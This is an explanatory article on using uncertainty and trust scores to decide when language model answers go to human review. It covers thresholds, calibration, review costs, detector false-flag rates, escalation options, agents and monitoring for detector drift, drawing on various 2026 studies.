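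The rule also assumes the score is calibrated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost. If every score is 0.10 too high, a threshold of 0.86 lets through answers with as little as a 76% chance of being right.

An operator with labelled answers can avoid this problem by trying several thresholds and keeping the one with the lowest average cost. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, did this for software that sends support tickets to the right department. A ticket cost 0 if the software routed it correctly, 1 if a person routed it and 5 if the software misrouted it. The rule gives a threshold of 0.80, but 0.60 worked best for a conventional text classifier, presumably because its probabilities were too low. On new tickets, the 0.60 threshold cut the average cost by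 38% and the share of tickets misrouted from 15.3% to 3.5%. These figures imply that about 30% of tickets went to a person.

Gupta also tested four language models, all small or old by current standards, each with and without examples in the prompt. The best got 47.7% of tickets right. With recalibrated scores and a threshold of 0.80, seven of the eight set-ups sent every ticket to a person, and the other routed 19 of 1,000 automatically. This was the right outcome because the models were not accurate enough for the job.

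A vendor can't set a default threshold to fit every operator's costs. NVIDIA's *Cleanlab Integration* describes a safety check that blocks answers with a TLM score below 0.6. Under the rule, that threshold suits an operator whose reviews are perfect and cost 40% as much as an error. In the example above, a review costs 10% as much as an error.

### When review costs more than it saves

Acting on a poor uncertainty score can be worse than having no score. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studied content moderation, where a review cost about 64% as much as an error. Review therefore reduces the total cost only if more than about 64% of the flagged decisions are wrong. The published results for GPT-4o-mini imply that about 35% of the flagged decisions were wrong when the score came from raw token probabilities, and about 71% when it came from a classifier trained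 on labelled decisions.

Bachar and colleagues report a cost of $127 for trusting every decision, $132 for using the best raw score and $38 for using the trained one. However, their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, because it leaves out the cost of the error and then subtracts that cost again. If the benefit is counted once, the raw score costs more than $200 and the trained score about $120 to $130. The trained score was clearly better than the raw one, but with reviews this expensive, it only about broke even with trusting every decision.

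### What a flag means when errors are rare

The same detector's flags are less reliable when it checks a better model. The table shows a detector that always flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Flags per 1,000 answers | Flagged answers that are wrong | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 250 | 180 | 72% |
| 10% | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| 2% | 110 | 12 | 11% |

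Replacing a model that gets 10% of answers wrong with one that gets 2% wrong cuts errors by 80% but flags by only 27%. The share of flagged answers that are right rises from 60% to about 89%, and reviewers may start to approve them without checking. That share is above the company's threshold of 0.86, so reviewing a flagged answer now costs more than it saves. The operator needs to lower the threshold so that the detector flags fewer answers.

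Fabricated references in scientific papers are a real case of rare errors. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether language models could tell if references were genuine. The models were judging text from elsewhere, but the same arithmetic applies to a trust score. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 15% of the genuine ones. If 2% of 10,000 references were faulty, it would catch 181 of the 200 and also flag about 1,500 genuine ones. One in six of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags would be right, but it would miss more than half of the faulty references. Fewer than one in 35 of DeepSeek-V3.2's flags would be right. Each false flag is an accusation against a named author, so Kim and colleagues recommend treating flags only as a reason for a person to check the reference.

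### What to do with a flagged answer

*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, argues that how a system responds to a doubtful answer should depend on why the answer is doubtful. The table compares the main options.

| Action | When it helps | What it needs from the score |
|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer | No answer is better than a wrong one | A good ranking and a threshold |
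| Ask the user to clarify | The question has several readings | A sign that ambiguity caused the doubt |
| Sample again and vote | Errors vary and the right answer is the most common | Several samples of the same question |
| Use a stronger model | The stronger model knows the answer | A sign that the two models would differ |
| Retrieve documents | The missing fact is written down somewhere | A sign that knowledge is missing |
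| Send to a person | Errors are expensive and the person can check | A calibrated probability |

Most trust scores can't distinguish ambiguity from missing knowledge, so an operator may also need to ask the model for a reason. Bachar and colleagues let the model answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". If evidence is missing, for example because a video has no transcript, the case goes to a senior reviewer. If the moderation policy doesn't cover the case, someone should update the policy, since reviewing such cases individually won't stop more from arriving.

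A low score is a good reason to call a stronger model only if that model is likely to do better. Neither model will be able to answer a question about an unpublished company rule, for example. *Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference* (2026) decides when to call a larger model from two signals, the smaller model's P(True) and its estimate of whether it knows the answer. Setting a threshold for such a system requires labelled cases. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) accepts a cheap judge's verdict when the judge is confident and otherwise sends the case to GPT-6. It sets the threshold so that, with 95% confidence, accuracy will fall by no more than two percentage points. With 96 labelled cases, the system typically sent 32% of verdicts to GPT-6. With 384, it sent only 13%, because more labels allowed a less cautious threshold.

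Retrieval can also create false alarms. When Kim and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 tools for looking up references, it wrongly flagged 43% of genuine references, up from 13% without the tools. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although each database lacks many real papers. Flagging a reference only when it is missing from several databases would be safer.

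### Extra calls, delay and staged scoring

Agreement scores need the most extra calls, but the samples can run alongside the original answer. A self-evaluation call has to wait until the answer is finished, so it always adds some delay.

Extra calls are often cheap compared with people's time. At one cent each, five extra calls for each of 1,000 answers cost $50, which the company in the example would recover if the better score removed ten needless $5 reviews a day. *RADE* similarly points out that a base model with a higher price per call can cost less overall if it leads to fewer retries, reviews and errors.

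Staged scoring saves most of the extra calls by using a many-call score only where a one-call score is unclear. Suppose every answer gets one self-evaluation call, and only the 30% with middling scores get five more samples. A thousand answers then need 2,500 extra calls instead of 6,000. However, an error with a high first score never reaches the second stage.

Kim and colleagues tested a system in which a rule-based program checks references against databases and passes only the ones it can't decide to a language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, the system caught 99% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the genuine ones. They developed the program alongside the test, so it would probably do worse on other data.

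### Training a small model to imitate the score

A distilled score comes from a small model trained to reproduce the output of a larger model or of a score that takes more computation. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to imitate GPT-4, using ten GPT-4 answers to each of 100 prompts. The small model reads each new GPT-4 answer once, and the score depends on how strongly the small model's raw token values support that answer. Scoring needs no further calls to GPT-4.

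The score's average AUROC was 0.73 over three sets of questions, compared with 0.62 for the best agreement score tested. Imitation explains only a small part of this difference. On questions about popular misconceptions, the same small model had an AUROC of 0.778 before any training and 0.808 after it. Most of the benefit seems to come from using a second model. The agreement scores also performed unusually badly, with semantic entropy having an AUROC of only 0.58 on trivia.

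An operator with access to the base model's weights can instead train a small classifier to predict semantic entropy from the hidden state. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes these classifiers as somewhat less accurate than semantic entropy itself, though they need no extra samples. Like semantic entropy, they can't be expected to catch errors the model repeats across samples.

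### Long answers, one claim at a time

A single score can't show which parts of a long answer are wrong, so the trust layer needs to split the answer into claims, score each one, and remove or mark the doubtful ones. The operator may also need a lower threshold than for short answers, because a detector that flags 10% of correct claims would put about three false flags in an answer with 32 correct claims.

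Comparing 32 claims against ten samples takes 320 entailment checks, plus a call to extract the claims. Claims are also harder to score than short answers. On questions about rivers, Chauhan and colleagues got an AUROC of only 0.71 for GPT-4o and 0.69 for GPT-4o-mini, even with trained combinations of scores.

Semantic entropy can give the same score to a claim that most samples support and a claim that most samples contradict. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) checks whether each of 25 samples supports, contradicts or doesn't address a claim, then calculates the entropy over those three results. The entropy is 0.17 whether 24 samples support the claim and one contradicts it or one supports it and 24 contradict it, although the claim is far more doubtful in the second case. The share of samples that support the claim distinguishes the two cases, since it is 96% in the first and 4% in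 the second.

Obeso and colleagues avoid extra samples by reading the hidden state as the model writes. They trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations, using labels from Claude 4 Sonnet with web search. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also made small adjustments to the model had 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a form of semantic entropy adapted to long answers. The probes add almost no computation, and a system can stop an answer as soon as a doubtful name appears. Probes trained on one model's answers also worked on other models' answers. The labels were imperfect. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50, and the labelling process missed about a fifth of the errors deliberately inserted in a test.

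### Answers based on documents

When the base model answers from a document, the operator needs to know whether the document supports the answer and whether the document is right. Suppose a shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14 but leaves the old policy in the chatbot's files. The chatbot answers "30 days", which matches the document but is false. Every sample is likely to agree, because each copies the same line.

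An entailment model can check whether the retrieved passage supports each claim, but not whether the passage is outdated. The operator has to check the documents separately, for example by giving each one an owner and an expiry date. Bouchard and colleagues also warn that methods comparing an answer with its source can approve text that merely repeats the prompt's wording.

Trust scores don't solve this problem well. The ones that Li and colleagues tested without labels were only moderately good at finding errors in such answers. Low agreement may still be a useful sign that the retrieved passages contradict each other or don't contain the answer.

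### Agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as databases or email. Small error rates add up over many steps. If each step is right 98% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, a 20-step task succeeds only 67% of the time.

An early error can also make later scores misleading. Suppose an agent opens the wrong patient's record in its second step and reads out a blood pressure in its ninth. Ten samples of the ninth step will all give the same number, because they start from the wrong record. Agreement can reveal this mistake only if the samples start before the second step, which means rerunning much of the task. Scoring each important step as it happens, especially before an action that the agent can't undo, usually takes less computation.

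*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) adds such a check to an agent that answers medical questions by writing database queries. The system can stop a run at any step or withhold the final answer. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points and withholding earns none, the system should give an answer only when the probability that the answer is right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. For a penalty of 10 points, the threshold is 0.91. Stopping early saves the remaining steps, but it can end a run that would have recovered.

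Agents are unreliable at deciding when to ask for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as approving loans, told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and recorded when they passed the decision to a person. GPT-5-mini did so half the time when the stated accuracy was 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano did so half the time when it was 91%. When an error cost four times as much as asking, a model should have asked whenever the stated accuracy was below 75%. GPT-5-mini chose the action with the lower expected cost 65% of the time by default, and 87% of the time when it reasoned for longer and the prompt stated the costs. Once the agent has a calibrated score, ordinary software can apply the rule exactly by comparing the score with the threshold.

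### Showing the score to people

A displayed score helps only if it changes what people do with the answer. The default warning in NVIDIA's example, "Don't place much confidence in this response", is little help to a user in a hurry because it doesn't indicate which part is doubtful or how to check it.

Showing reviewers several likely answers may be more useful than showing one answer with a confidence score. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) cites research by Straitouri and colleagues in which experts made better decisions when a conformal method narrowed their options to a set of likely answers. A reviewer who sees "16, 18 or 20" instead of "18, 50% confident" has specific alternatives to check.

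Cui and colleagues cite studies suggesting that users easily overlook the plausible wrong answers that larger models give. A score might help users notice these mistakes, but it can also make people too trusting. Chauhan and colleagues warn that a good detector could create a false sense of security. None of this shows whether a percentage beside an answer helps ordinary users. An operator can test this by showing the score to a random half of users and comparing how often each group acts on wrong answers and rejects right ones.

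### Noticing when the detector gets worse

A detector can get worse without any change to its own code. Kim and colleagues' tests show three ways in which this can happen:

- **The model changes.** Between May and September 2026, the share of genuine references that Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged rose from 7% to 15%, although the model's name stayed the same.
- **The prompt changes.** Rewording the prompt moved the rate of false flags by 10 to 37 percentage points, while the ranking of the models hardly changed.
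- **The questions change.** GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of genuine references to papers from 2021–2023, but 76% of those to papers from 2024–2025.

The share of answers flagged each day gives an early warning with no extra work, since a sudden jump usually means that something has changed. But it doesn't show whether accuracy has changed, and it won't move if the model confidently repeats a new error. Reviewing only the flagged answers would miss such errors too.

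The operator therefore needs to keep labelling a random sample that includes accepted answers. Suppose the detector accepts 85% of answers and flags 15%, and in the latest labelled sample 5% of the accepted answers and 40% of the flagged ones are wrong. The model's overall error rate is $0.85 \times 5\% + 0.15 \times 40\%$, or about 10%. Each group has to be weighted by its share of all answers because the operator may label flagged answers more often than accepted ones.

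Small samples reveal only large changes in the error rate. If the rate among accepted answers rises from 2% to 4%, a monthly sample of 200 would contain about eight errors instead of four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rise to 6% would produce about 12 errors and be much easier to notice. A fixed set of a few hundred questions with known answers gives a quicker check, because the operator can run it on the same day as any change to the model or prompt, but it won't reveal a change in what users ask.

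A system can also flag questions unlike those in its labelled data and send them to a person. Yu and colleagues tried this by moving their river model to ten other measuring stations. The check flagged every case, so the system sent everything for review. Reviewing everything was cheapest at eight of the ten stations, but only if the reviewers were perfect and had unlimited time. The company with 100 reviews a day could not check all 1,000 answers after changing its base model. It could give the new model to a tenth of its users first, review every answer they get, and use those labels to set a new threshold before switching everyone else.
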